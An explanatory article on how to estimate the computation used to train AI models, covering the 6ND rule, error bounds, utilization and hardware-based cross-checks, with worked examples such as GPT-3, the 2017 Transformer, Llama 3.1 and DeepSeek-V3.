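# Order-of-magnitude estimates of the computation needed to train an AI model

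## What training compute is and what a rough estimate of it claims

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The counts are so large that people write them in powers of ten, with 1e25 standing for a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a learning machine from 1958, took 7e5 FLOP to train, according to *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*. The same article estimates up to 3e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, which is almost twenty orders of magnitude more. An order-of-magnitude estimate is meant to give the right power of ten and little more.

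### From one multiplication to a training run

Nearly all large models today are neural networks. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. N is the number of parameters. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, and repeated text counts each time it is processed.

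Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the chips run data through the network layer by layer to produce a prediction, which for a language model is usually of the next token. In the backward pass, they start from the error in that prediction and work back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error and fetches more data.

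Suppose a layer connects 1,024 input values to 4,096 output values, with one parameter for each connection, or about 4.2 million parameters. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running total. That makes two FLOP per parameter, or 8.4 million FLOP per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or about 16.8 million. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, explains that each layer needs two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, a result the previous layer needs for its own calculations. The total is about 25 million FLOP per token, or six per parameter. The 6ND rule, the usual shortcut for language models,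 multiplies this six by the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

Another common mistake comes from counting a multiplication and its addition inconsistently. Chips carry out the pair as one instruction, the fused multiply-add, and some authors and measuring programs count it as one operation. Chip makers usually count it as two when they state a chip's peak speed, and Epoch AI does the same. Anyone who divides a paper's count of multiply-adds by a chip's rated speed will therefore be wrong by a factor of two, and the error won't be visible in the result.

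Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its database documentation that deals with missing figures, applies no discount for low precision, and the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally. Two runs of 1e25 FLOP may therefore have cost quite different amounts of money and used quite different amounts of chip time.

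FLOP is a unit of computation and FLOP/s is a unit of speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The notation is confusing because many papers write "FLOPs" for the plural and "FLOPS" for the speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of close to 1e15 FLOP/s, or one petaFLOP/s, with 16-bit numbers. A machine that ran at one petaFLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) would perform 8.64e19 operations. This is a petaFLOP/s-day, which is an amount of computation despite the "per second" in its name, and most people round it to 1e20 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) use the simple formula to estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP, or about 440,000 petaFLOP/s-days. Real chips run well below their peak speed, so such a run takes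 considerably more than 440,000 H100-days.

Unless the text says otherwise, "training compute" here means the final training run alone, without the experiments that came before it.

### Who needs the figure

Forecasters use training compute to track how fast the field is growing and to guess what the next models will be able to do. *Please Report Your Compute* states that the compute behind notable models doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every six months afterwards. Other researchers need the figure to work out how much compute it would take to repeat an experiment, or whether a new model beats an old one because of a better method or only because its developer used more compute.

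Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Erben and colleagues defend using training compute as the measure because a developer can estimate it before development starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design, and it rises with cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. They concede that compute is only loosely linked to capability, since better algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute, and they recommend the threshold only for identifying the ten or twenty most advanced models.

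The Act leaves developers to calculate training compute themselves. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two usual methods and allows any other, so long as the developer judges the figure accurate to within 30%. That is more accurate than outsiders can manage, and developers can achieve it only because they have their own records of chips, hours and data. Even then the result is approximate because, as Erben and colleagues point out, software drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect the number of operations the hardware performs.

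Outsiders mostly have no such records. Academic papers have left out compute more because reporting it isn't customary than because of secrecy. *Please Report Your Compute* found that none of the papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously. Secrecy is a bigger factor at frontier companies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. Outsiders would use those figures to work out the compute.

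Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop comes from changes to the index, because the team replaced more than half of its 100 indicators, made others stricter and added companies it had not scored before. Those changes less easily explain why AI21 Labs, which reported in 2024 that training its model had taken 6e23 FLOP, gave no such figure for its newer model in 2025.

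Even if developers disclosed all their training records, forecasters would have none for models that nobody has built yet. They could not look up how much computation a 2029 model might need, or whether anyone could train a particular hypothetical system at all.

### Point estimates and bounds

A point estimate is a single best guess, and the truth may lie on either side of it. The true value is at or above a lower bound, and at or below an upper bound. A reader who mistakes one kind of figure for another can draw a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

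An analyst trying to determine whether a model passed the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP might have a best guess of 2e25, possibly wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The resulting range, about 7e24 to 6e25, includes the threshold, so the guess makes it more likely that the model passed but doesn't settle the question. A sound lower bound of 1.2e25 would show that the model passed, even if the true figure were twenty times higher, and a sound upper bound of 8e24 would show that it didn't. A loose bound can therefore be more useful than a good guess, provided it is a lower bound above the threshold or an upper bound below it. But each bound limits the figure in only one direction. An upper bound of 1e27 FLOP rules out a claim of 1e28 but doesn't help determine whether the run used 1e26 or 1e22.

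To build an upper bound, the analyst chooses a high value for every input, using the most chips the developer could have had, the longest plausible run and the highest efficiency on record. For a lower bound, the analyst chooses low values throughout. Erben and colleagues report that large runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year, so a point estimate might use three months and an upper bound a full year. Many published calculations go wrong by mixing the two approaches, for example by combining a high chip count with a typical running time and a low efficiency. The result is not a bound, and there is no particular reason to prefer it as a best guess. If the "longest plausible" run is based on someone's judgement, the bound is only as reliable as that judgement.

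### How wide is the error?

Epoch AI assigns one of three grades to the estimates in its database. Each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this definition dates from June 2024. The intervals are expressed as factors, so "within 3x" means from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The last column below applies each grade to a hypothetical model estimated at 3e25 FLOP.

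| Grade | 90% interval | Orders of magnitude either way | Typical evidence | Range for an estimate of 3e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | about 0.5 | The developer reports the figure, or everything needed to calculate it | 1e25 to 9e25 |
| Likely | within 10x | 1 | An important detail is missing, and a wrong assumption about it could change the result severalfold | 3e24 to 3e26 |
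| Speculative | within about 31x | about 1.5 | Chips, running time or other main ingredients are themselves guesses within a credible range | about 1e24 to 9e26 |

An estimate can rest on incomplete evidence and still get Epoch AI's top grade, Confident. For example, developers often don't report utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. For language models it is typically between 30% and 50%, so a guess in the middle will usually be close. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is one grade lower because the missing details matter more. Its developers reported training it for a week on one chip, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. The estimate for GPT-4 is graded Speculative because Epoch AI had to piece together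 the hardware and training duration from secondhand reports.

The database gives each model a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain value that is filled in. A model with well-documented compute and a guessed parameter count therefore gets a lower grade than its compute figure alone deserves.

Whether a tenfold error matters depends on how the estimate is used. If compute doubles every six months, a tenfold error misplaces a model by about 20 months on the trend line, and a threefold error by nine or ten. A forecaster fitting a line through hundreds of models can tolerate such errors as long as they aren't all in the same direction. But even a threefold error is too large for a regulator deciding whether a model close to a compute threshold exceeds it.

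### How errors combine

An estimate of training compute is nearly always a product, such as the number of chips times the running time times the speed each chip actually reaches. Errors in a product multiply, so they are easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. The midpoint between 1e24 and 1e26 on this scale is 1e25, while the ordinary average is about 5e25, which is close to the top of the range on the logarithmic scale.

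Suppose that an analyst knows the number of chips to within 3x, the running time to within 3x and the effective speed to within 2x, each as a 90% interval. In base-ten logarithms those errors are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.30. If they are independent, they will seldom all be large and in the same direction at once, and the standard rule for independent errors is to add their squares and take the square root:

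√(0.48² + 0.48² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.74, and 10^0.74 ≈ 5.5

The estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 5.5, but if all three errors are in the same direction, they multiply to a factor of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

An analyst can also use the rule to decide which input to research further. Knowing the speed exactly would reduce the combined error only from 5.5x to 4.7x, while knowing the chip count exactly would reduce it to 3.7x. When one error is much larger than the rest, it accounts for nearly all of the combined error. For example, errors of 10x and 2x combine to 11x, so reducing the smaller one barely helps.

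The assumption that the errors are independent may not hold. If the chip count and the running time both come from one leaked account, and its author exaggerated, both are too high, and the true error lies somewhere between 5.5x and 18x. Dependence can also reduce the error. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. An analyst who works from that total and guesses too many chips must then guess too few days, so the two mistakes cancel exactly.

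The right figure for a bound is 18x, because a bound has to hold even when every ingredient errs in the same direction, but this makes the margin very wide. If the three errors are independent and follow the bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the true value will exceed 18 times the point estimate in about 1 case in 400, and 5.5 times the point estimate in about 1 case in 20.

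## Counting operations from a model's size and training data

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), an outsider can estimate the training compute as 6 × N × D operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) introduced this 6ND rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how language models improve with size. Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from chips and running time whenever a source gives enough detail, because estimating from chips usually requires guessing their utilization.

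### From one layer to a whole model

Training a single layer takes six operations per parameter for each token. The same figure applies to a whole language model because nearly all its parameters are in such layers.

Most language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017. A Transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself.

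In the attention part, three blocks of d × d parameters turn the token's d numbers into a query, a key and a value. The model compares queries with keys to decide which other tokens matter, and then mixes the values of those tokens. A fourth block of d × d parameters combines the results, so the attention part has 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part usually expands the d numbers to 4d and shrinks them back to d, which takes another 8d². A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters, and the whole model has

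N ≈ 12 × number of layers × d²

The forward pass takes 2N operations per token and the backward pass about 4N, so over D tokens the total is

training compute ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

The standard estimate is still that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio for models that reason at length before they answer.

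The derivation holds only if training uses every parameter exactly once for each token. The estimate 6ND is too high if the network skips some parameters and too low if it uses the same parameter many times.

### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient test because Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published both its design and their own compute figure. The model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its layers contain

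12 × 96 × 12,288² ≈ 173.9 billion parameters

A table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary adds 0.62 billion parameters, and a smaller table for the 2,048 positions in the context adds 0.03 billion. The total is 174.6 billion, which people round to 175 billion. The run processed 300 billion tokens:

6 × 174.6e9 × 300e9 ≈ 3.14e23 FLOP

This is about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. The compute table in the paper's appendix also gives 3.14e23 FLOP, and the rounded parameter count would give 3.15e23. The agreement shows that the inputs and the arithmetic are right, but it doesn't independently test the rule, because Brown and colleagues also multiplied parameters by tokens by six instead of measuring the computation.

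Their table also shows why parameter counts alone are a poor guide to compute. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, has 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens. Training it took 4.3e21 FLOP. The 2.65-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is more than seven times as large but took about the same compute, 4.8e21 FLOP, because it processed only 300 billion tokens.

### What the rule leaves out

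The comparison of queries with keys uses no parameters, so a count of parameters misses it. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller formula for the forward pass:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × number of layers × context length × d

They then drop the last term, because their models were wide and their context was only 1,024 tokens. Brown and colleagues also ignore it, estimating that it is typically less than 10% of the total for the models in their table. By the formula, the omitted term for the full GPT-3 is about 1.4% of the computation for the parameters. For the smallest GPT-3, which is only 768 wide, it would be 22% if every layer compared each token with the whole context, but half the layers used a sparse pattern that takes less computation. The share also rises with the length of the input.

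Other omissions are smaller. A Transformer adds small correction terms (biases), rescales numbers between layers and passes some of them through simple nonlinear functions. These steps take a few operations per number, whereas multiplying by a d × d block of parameters takes 2d operations per number produced, or nearly 25,000 in GPT-3.

The rule also ignores the operations needed to adjust the parameters. The training program adjusts them once per batch, a group of tokens it processes together. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, so the forward and backward passes performed about 19 million operations per parameter for each adjustment. The adjustment itself added perhaps a dozen or two per parameter. Epoch AI notes that the adjustment becomes significant only with small batches, where it can raise the ratio of backward to forward work from two to about three.

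The main omissions become relatively smaller as models grow. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives this for models that keep the same ratio of depth to width. In such a family, N grows with the cube of the width. Relative to 2N, the context term therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of N, and the output term, which is the computation that turns the last layer's numbers into a choice of token, shrinks in inverse proportion to the two-thirds power of N. A model with 1,000 times the parameters, but the same context length and vocabulary, has a context term ten times smaller relative to 2N and an output term a hundred times smaller. The rule is therefore most accurate for very large models with short inputs.

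### Tokens processed and tokens collected

D can be larger or smaller than the number of tokens in the dataset. The two are easy to confuse because papers often describe the dataset in detail but mention the length of the training run only once.

The datasets for GPT-3 contained 499 billion tokens. The training run covered less than half of the largest dataset, a filtered collection of web pages, but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Using all 499 billion tokens to estimate the training computation gives 5.2e23 FLOP, which is two thirds too high.

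The error is larger, and in the opposite direction, for the standard runs of Kaplan and colleagues. Their training data came to about 22 billion tokens. Each run took 250,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, so it processed

250,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 131 billion tokens

That is almost six passes over the data, so an estimate from the dataset's size alone would be almost six times too low. Kaplan and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the rule as 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in a batch and S is the number of steps. The safest source for D is the product of B and S, if a paper reports both. If it reports only the dataset's size and the number of passes (epochs), the analyst has to multiply those instead.

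Some models learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. All tokens still count towards D, including the ones the model isn't asked to predict. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), which describes such models, points out that hidden and visible tokens pass through the same layers and need the same amount of computation.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate blocks called experts. A small calculation, the router, picks a few experts for each token, and the token needs only the arithmetic of those experts. Training still sets all the parameters, because different tokens go to different experts over the whole run. Recent models still use this design, including the series that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, in which each expert layer also has shared experts that process every token.

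The N in 6ND must therefore be the number of active parameters. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study that estimates the emissions from training models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, adds up the parameters outside the experts and those of the experts chosen for a token. Suppose a model has 5 billion parameters outside its experts and 95 billion inside them, and the router in each layer chooses 4 of 64 equal experts. The active parameters are

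5 + 95 × 4/64 ≈ 10.9 billion

and an estimate from the full 100 billion would be about nine times too high.

Real models can be sparser than that. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI, 2026) describes the data for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its pretraining, the long main phase of training, used 17 trillion tokens.

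| Parameters used for N | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 400 billion | 6 × 400e9 × 17e12 | 4.1e25 FLOP |
| Active, 13 billion | 6 × 13e9 × 17e12 | 1.3e24 FLOP |

The wrong choice inflates the estimate by a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude. This error is as large as the margin Epoch AI allows for its least certain estimates, even though both inputs are published here. It would also put Trinity Large at four times the European Union's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, when its pretraining used less than a seventh of the threshold.

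Dense models don't have this risk because they use all their parameters for every token. DatologyAI also trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. It reports 1.8e22 and 4.8e22 FLOP, exactly what 6ND gives.

### Other cases where parameters and operations part ways

Early translation models and some later language models have an encoder that reads the input text and a decoder that writes the output. Each token passes through only one of them, so only about half the parameters are used to process it. Brown and colleagues correct for this in Google's T5. Its largest version has 11 billion parameters and processed 1 trillion tokens, which would give 6.6e22 FLOP under the uncorrected rule. Their corrected count is 3.3e22 FLOP.

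The embedding, the vocabulary table at the start of a language model, needs no arithmetic in the forward pass because the program only looks up and copies the row for each token. At the output, the model uses a table of the same size to score every token in the vocabulary, and each parameter in that table takes part in a multiplication and an addition. Kaplan and colleagues leave these tables out of the parameter count N because this gave them cleaner trend lines. A later study by Hoffmann and colleagues includes them, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024).

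For the full-size GPT-3, including or leaving out the embedding tables changes the result by less than 1%. In the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, the layers have 85 million and the vocabulary table has 39 million, nearly a third of the total. Leaving out the tables would give 1.5e20 FLOP, while Brown and colleagues report 2.25e20. The higher figure is more accurate because the table's output step takes substantial computation. The model must use the same vocabulary table for input and output, since the published parameter total is too small to include two. *Distillation Scaling Laws* warns that ignoring these parameters and their operations biases estimates for small models.

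Other models use separate tables for input and output, and counting the input table's parameters then overstates the number of operations. The models in *LLaDA MoE v2* have separate tables, and their reported active parameter counts include both. In a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with a vocabulary of 150,000, a width of 2,048 and 1.5 billion active parameters, the input table alone would make up about a fifth of the active parameters.

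Convolutional networks, a common design for images, break the rule much more badly. They move small filters across an image and apply the same parameters at every position. Epoch AI gives an example in which the image is 400 by 400 points, with five values at each point. The first layer has 16 filters, and each covers a square of 5 by 5 points. This makes 16 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 2,000 parameters. The filters move two points at a time, so they stop at 200 × 200 = 40,000 positions, and the forward pass takes

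2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6e8 FLOP

Counting two operations per parameter would give 4,000 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 40,000. Epoch AI recommends counting connections, or individual uses of a parameter, instead of parameters. Two operations per connection is also correct for convolutional networks.

The text of that example nevertheless gives 1.024e12 FLOP for the layer. It uses a formula that squares the image's height and width and omits the size of the filter, although the table of layers in the same article has the correct formula. The network's other large layer, a recurrent layer that processes a sequence of images one at a time, takes 1.3e9 FLOP per image. With the correct formula, the recurrent layer accounts for most of the computation, and the total for the training run falls from 7.9e18 to about 1.1e16 FLOP, a factor of 700.

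### The 2017 Transformer, layer by layer

When a parameter count is missing or misleading, an analyst can add up the operations in each layer from a description of the design. Software can do this too, but Epoch AI found that such tools can be very inaccurate because they omit operations their developers didn't cover. Epoch AI's article and its database documentation both show the manual method on the original Transformer, the translation model presented in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The example uses the larger of the paper's two versions, which has a width of 1,024, six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with 18 attention parts and 12 feed-forward parts in total.

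Each attention part has 16 heads, which are smaller attention calculations that run side by side. In "Attention Is All You Need", the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values each have 1,024 rows and 64 columns, so a head takes in all 1,024 numbers and outputs 64. Epoch AI instead gives 64 as the size of each head's input.

For an average sequence of 20 tokens, Epoch AI's formula for one attention part, with the correct input width, becomes

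2 × 16 × (1,024 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) ≈ 8.5e6 FLOP per token

The first product inside the brackets is the number of operations needed to produce the queries, keys and values (3 × 64 = 192 numbers), the next is for comparing each token with the others, and the last is for the block that combines the heads. With an input width of 64, the result is only 2.6e6. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

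| Part of the network | Input width of 64 | Input width of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 attention parts | 4.6e7 | 1.5e8 |
| 12 feed-forward parts | 2.0e8 | 2.0e8 |
| Output layer | 6.1e7 | 6.1e7 |
| Forward pass, FLOP per token | 3.1e8 | 4.2e8 |
| Whole training run, FLOP | 7.0e18 | 9.3e18 |

The last row multiplies the forward pass by three, to include the backward pass, and then by 25,000 tokens per step and 300,000 steps. Epoch AI's total is 6.97e18 FLOP. The correction more than triples the operations counted for attention but raises the total by only 34%, because the feed-forward parts and the output layer account for most of the operations and don't change.

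The mistake is hard to spot from the parameter count because a second error nearly cancels it. Epoch AI's version of the network has about 210 million parameters, close to the 213 million in the original paper. Its narrow heads remove some 54 million parameters from the attention parts, but it counts three separate vocabulary tables of 31 million each, whereas Vaswani and colleagues used a single table for the encoder's input, the decoder's input and the output. With full-width heads and one table for the paper's vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, the total is 214 million. The errors don't cancel in the operation count, because looking up a token requires no arithmetic, so the extra tables add no FLOP.

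The 6ND rule offers another check if it accounts for the model's encoder-decoder structure. Each batch held about 25,000 source-language tokens and 25,000 target-language tokens, or 15 billion tokens over the run. Each token passes through half of the 213 million parameters, so the rule gives 9.6e18 FLOP, within 3% of the corrected count. The layer-by-layer calculation can count 25,000 tokens per step through the whole network because one source token and one target token together make one pass through the encoder and decoder.

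Vaswani and colleagues give a higher, hardware-based figure of 2.3e19 FLOP, which they got by multiplying the running time of 3.5 days by eight Nvidia P100 chips and 9.5e12 FLOP/s per chip. They describe that speed as sustained, but it is close to the chip's peak. If the corrected count is right, the chips averaged about 3.9e12 FLOP/s, or 41% of the assumed speed. The uncorrected count would imply 30%. Both percentages are believable for training runs, so comparing the count with the hardware figure could not have revealed the error in the heads.

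An analyst who forgot to halve the parameters would count every operation twice and get 1.9e19 FLOP from the 6ND rule. This looks like a better match for the published 2.3e19 only because the published figure is for chips running near full speed.

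## Estimating from chips, running time and money

A developer that keeps its model's size and data secret may still reveal which chips it used and for how long. An analyst can then work out how many operations the chips could have performed at full speed and multiply the result by their utilization, the share of that speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

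Many developers multiply the chips by the time themselves and report chip-hours or chip-days, which is all the formula needs.

For ImageGPT, Epoch AI combines OpenAI's figure of 2,500 V100-days with the V100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 1.25e14 FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%:

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company training a model in 2020 would probably have used them. It also had to guess the utilization, and a value of 50% would raise the result to 1.35e22 FLOP. A wrong guess about the number format would change the estimate more, because the V100's peak speed with 32-bit numbers is about an eighth of its 16-bit peak.

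### Why chips run below their peak speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic circuits are always busy, and during training they are often idle. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, lists the main causes. Some steps, such as rescaling numbers between layers, involve little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing, so memory speed limits them. Chips working on the same model also have to exchange results, and they sit idle when they can't do this while computing.

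Training a large model involves a further delay, because developers often split its layers into p stages on different chips and send each batch through in m portions. The later stages are idle when a batch begins and the earlier ones when it ends, which wastes (p − 1)/(p + m − 1) of the time. With 4 stages and 12 portions, the loss is 20%.

These delays are why large runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilization. Epoch AI measured up to 75% for convolutional networks on single chips, which have no other chips to wait for. Among large language models, it cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Utilization can also change within a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, reports 43% for the largest model on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Utilization fell to 38% when the team lengthened the training sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens.

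If a developer states how many tokens each chip processes per second, there is no need to guess. Meta's earlier LLaMA 65B processed about 380 tokens per second on each Nvidia A100, which has a 16-bit peak of 3.12e14 FLOP/s. At six operations per parameter and token, this makes

6 × 65e9 × 380 / 3.12e14 ≈ 47.5%

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.5% from the same speed with a fuller count of the model's operations.

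Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilization. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small models with different numbers of experts. Average utilization was 35.7% with one expert and 22.0% with 32, and the models with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many chip-hours as matching models with one. An analyst who assumes 40% utilization for such a model may therefore overestimate its compute by a factor of nearly two.

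An upper bound requires the highest achievable utilization. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites 7.945e14 FLOP/s as the highest speed at which an H100 multiplies matrices in practice, which is 80% of its rated peak. The training runs in that study used 128 chips and averaged 56%.

### Recomputed operations

Some published utilization figures are too high to use in the formula because they include repeated calculations. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many training programs discard some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight.

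The formula for training compute requires model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which excludes the repeated operations, rather than hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), which includes them. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a program for predicting the speed of AI hardware, cites both figures for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. PaLM's HFU was 57.8% and its MFU was 46.2%, so an analyst who used HFU would overestimate the training compute by 25%.

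Speeds in FLOP/s can have the same problem. Megatron-LM's developers calculate running time for their widely used training program by counting eight operations per parameter per token. Multiplying chip-seconds by a speed measured this way gives 8ND instead of 6ND, which is a third too high.

### Reading the peak speed from a data sheet

A chip's peak speed depends on the length of the numbers it calculates with, and choosing the wrong peak can cause a larger error than a poor guess at utilization. Nvidia rates the H100 at 9.89e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.979e15 with 8-bit numbers. The newer B200 can also use 4-bit numbers, and its peak speed doubles each time the number length is halved, from about 2.25e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits to about 9e15 at 4 bits.

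Data sheets also list speeds for sparse matrices. Recent Nvidia chips can skip the zeros in a matrix if two of every four numbers are zero, and Nvidia doubles the rated speed for this case. These figures have an asterisk on the A100's data sheet. Epoch AI advises against using them because they are relevant only to running a finished model. Training normally uses dense matrices, which have few zeros to skip.

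The H100's sparse speed at 16 bits is the same as its dense speed at 8 bits, 1.979e15 FLOP/s, so if a paper cites this number without explanation, it could be either speed. A mistake about sparsity can also combine with a mistake about precision. The B200's highest advertised speed, for sparse matrices of 4-bit numbers, is about eight times its speed for dense matrices of 16-bit numbers, so using it for an ordinary 16-bit run would make the estimate almost an order of magnitude too high.

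### Checking the hardware against the operation count

Some developers disclose chip-hours as well as the model's size and the amount of training data. An analyst can then calculate the compute with the 6ND rule and divide it by what the chips could have done at full speed. The result is the implied utilization, and an implausible value means at least one input is wrong.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's report gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which agrees with the 6ND rule for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's figure for the chip time, which also appears on Replicate's *meta / meta-llama-3.1-405b-instruct*, a page for users of the model, is 30.84 million GPU-hours. The chips were H100s, so

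30.84e6 × 3,600 × 9.89e14 ≈ 1.10e26 FLOP at full speed

3.8e25 / 1.10e26 ≈ 35%

This is plausible, but slightly below the 38% to 43% that Meta measured. Part of the difference arises because the 6ND rule leaves out attention comparisons. Nvidia counts 2.17e16 operations for each training sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the rule gives, and the excess is about the size of those comparisons. Nvidia's count implies a utilization of 38%. Interruptions may account for the rest, because chip-hours can include time when the run has stopped. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips and another 72 from faults in the chips' memory.

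The same check can catch a wrong running time. Some secondhand accounts give the running time as 54 days on 16,384 chips. That is only 21 million chip-hours and would require 50% utilization, well above anything Meta reported. The 54 days are the period for which Meta counted interruptions. At 16,384 chips, 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which collects developers' figures for many models, training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links to other chips but the same peak speed for this arithmetic. The operation count is 3.3e24 FLOP. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 9.9e24 FLOP in those hours,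 so the implied utilization is 33%.

That percentage uses the 16-bit peak speed, but DeepSeek did part of the training with 8-bit numbers, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions. Against the 8-bit peak, the same 3.3e24 FLOP gives a utilization of only 17%. The choice of peak matters to an analyst who has only the chip-hours and assumes a typical utilization of 40%. The 8-bit peak would then give 7.9e24 FLOP, which is 2.4 times too high, while the 16-bit peak would give 4.0e24.

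*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures. The check can only partly settle this. Even at the full 16-bit speed, training would have taken 0.92 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported three times that, so its figure isn't impossibly low. But if the true figure were twice what DeepSeek reported, the implied utilization would be about 17%, which is also believable for a mixture-of-experts model.

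A model from 2026 allows a more detailed comparison. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe an Italian mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens. They calculated its compute from the hardware, stage by stage. The main stage took 235,000 hours on A100s at 21% utilization:

235,000 × 3,600 × 3.12e14 × 0.21 ≈ 5.5e22 FLOP

The later stages ran less efficiently, at 14% utilization for training on long texts and 8% for a stage with specially selected data, but raised the total to only 5.7e22 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives 4.5e22, so the hardware figure is 27% higher. Rounding explains some of the difference. Ciarfaglia and colleagues also state that 20.27% of the model's 16 billion parameters are active, or about 3.24 billion, which would raise the 6ND estimate to 4.9e22. The remaining difference is small enough to come from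 attention or from recomputed operations in the measured utilization.

| Model | Operation count (6ND) | Reported chip-hours | FLOP at full 16-bit speed | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 30.84 million (H100) | 1.1e26 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 2.788 million (H800) | 9.9e24 | 33% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2e24 | 1.376 million (H100) | 4.9e24 | 24% |
| EngGPT2 | 4.5e22 | 250,000 (A100) | 2.8e23 | 16% |

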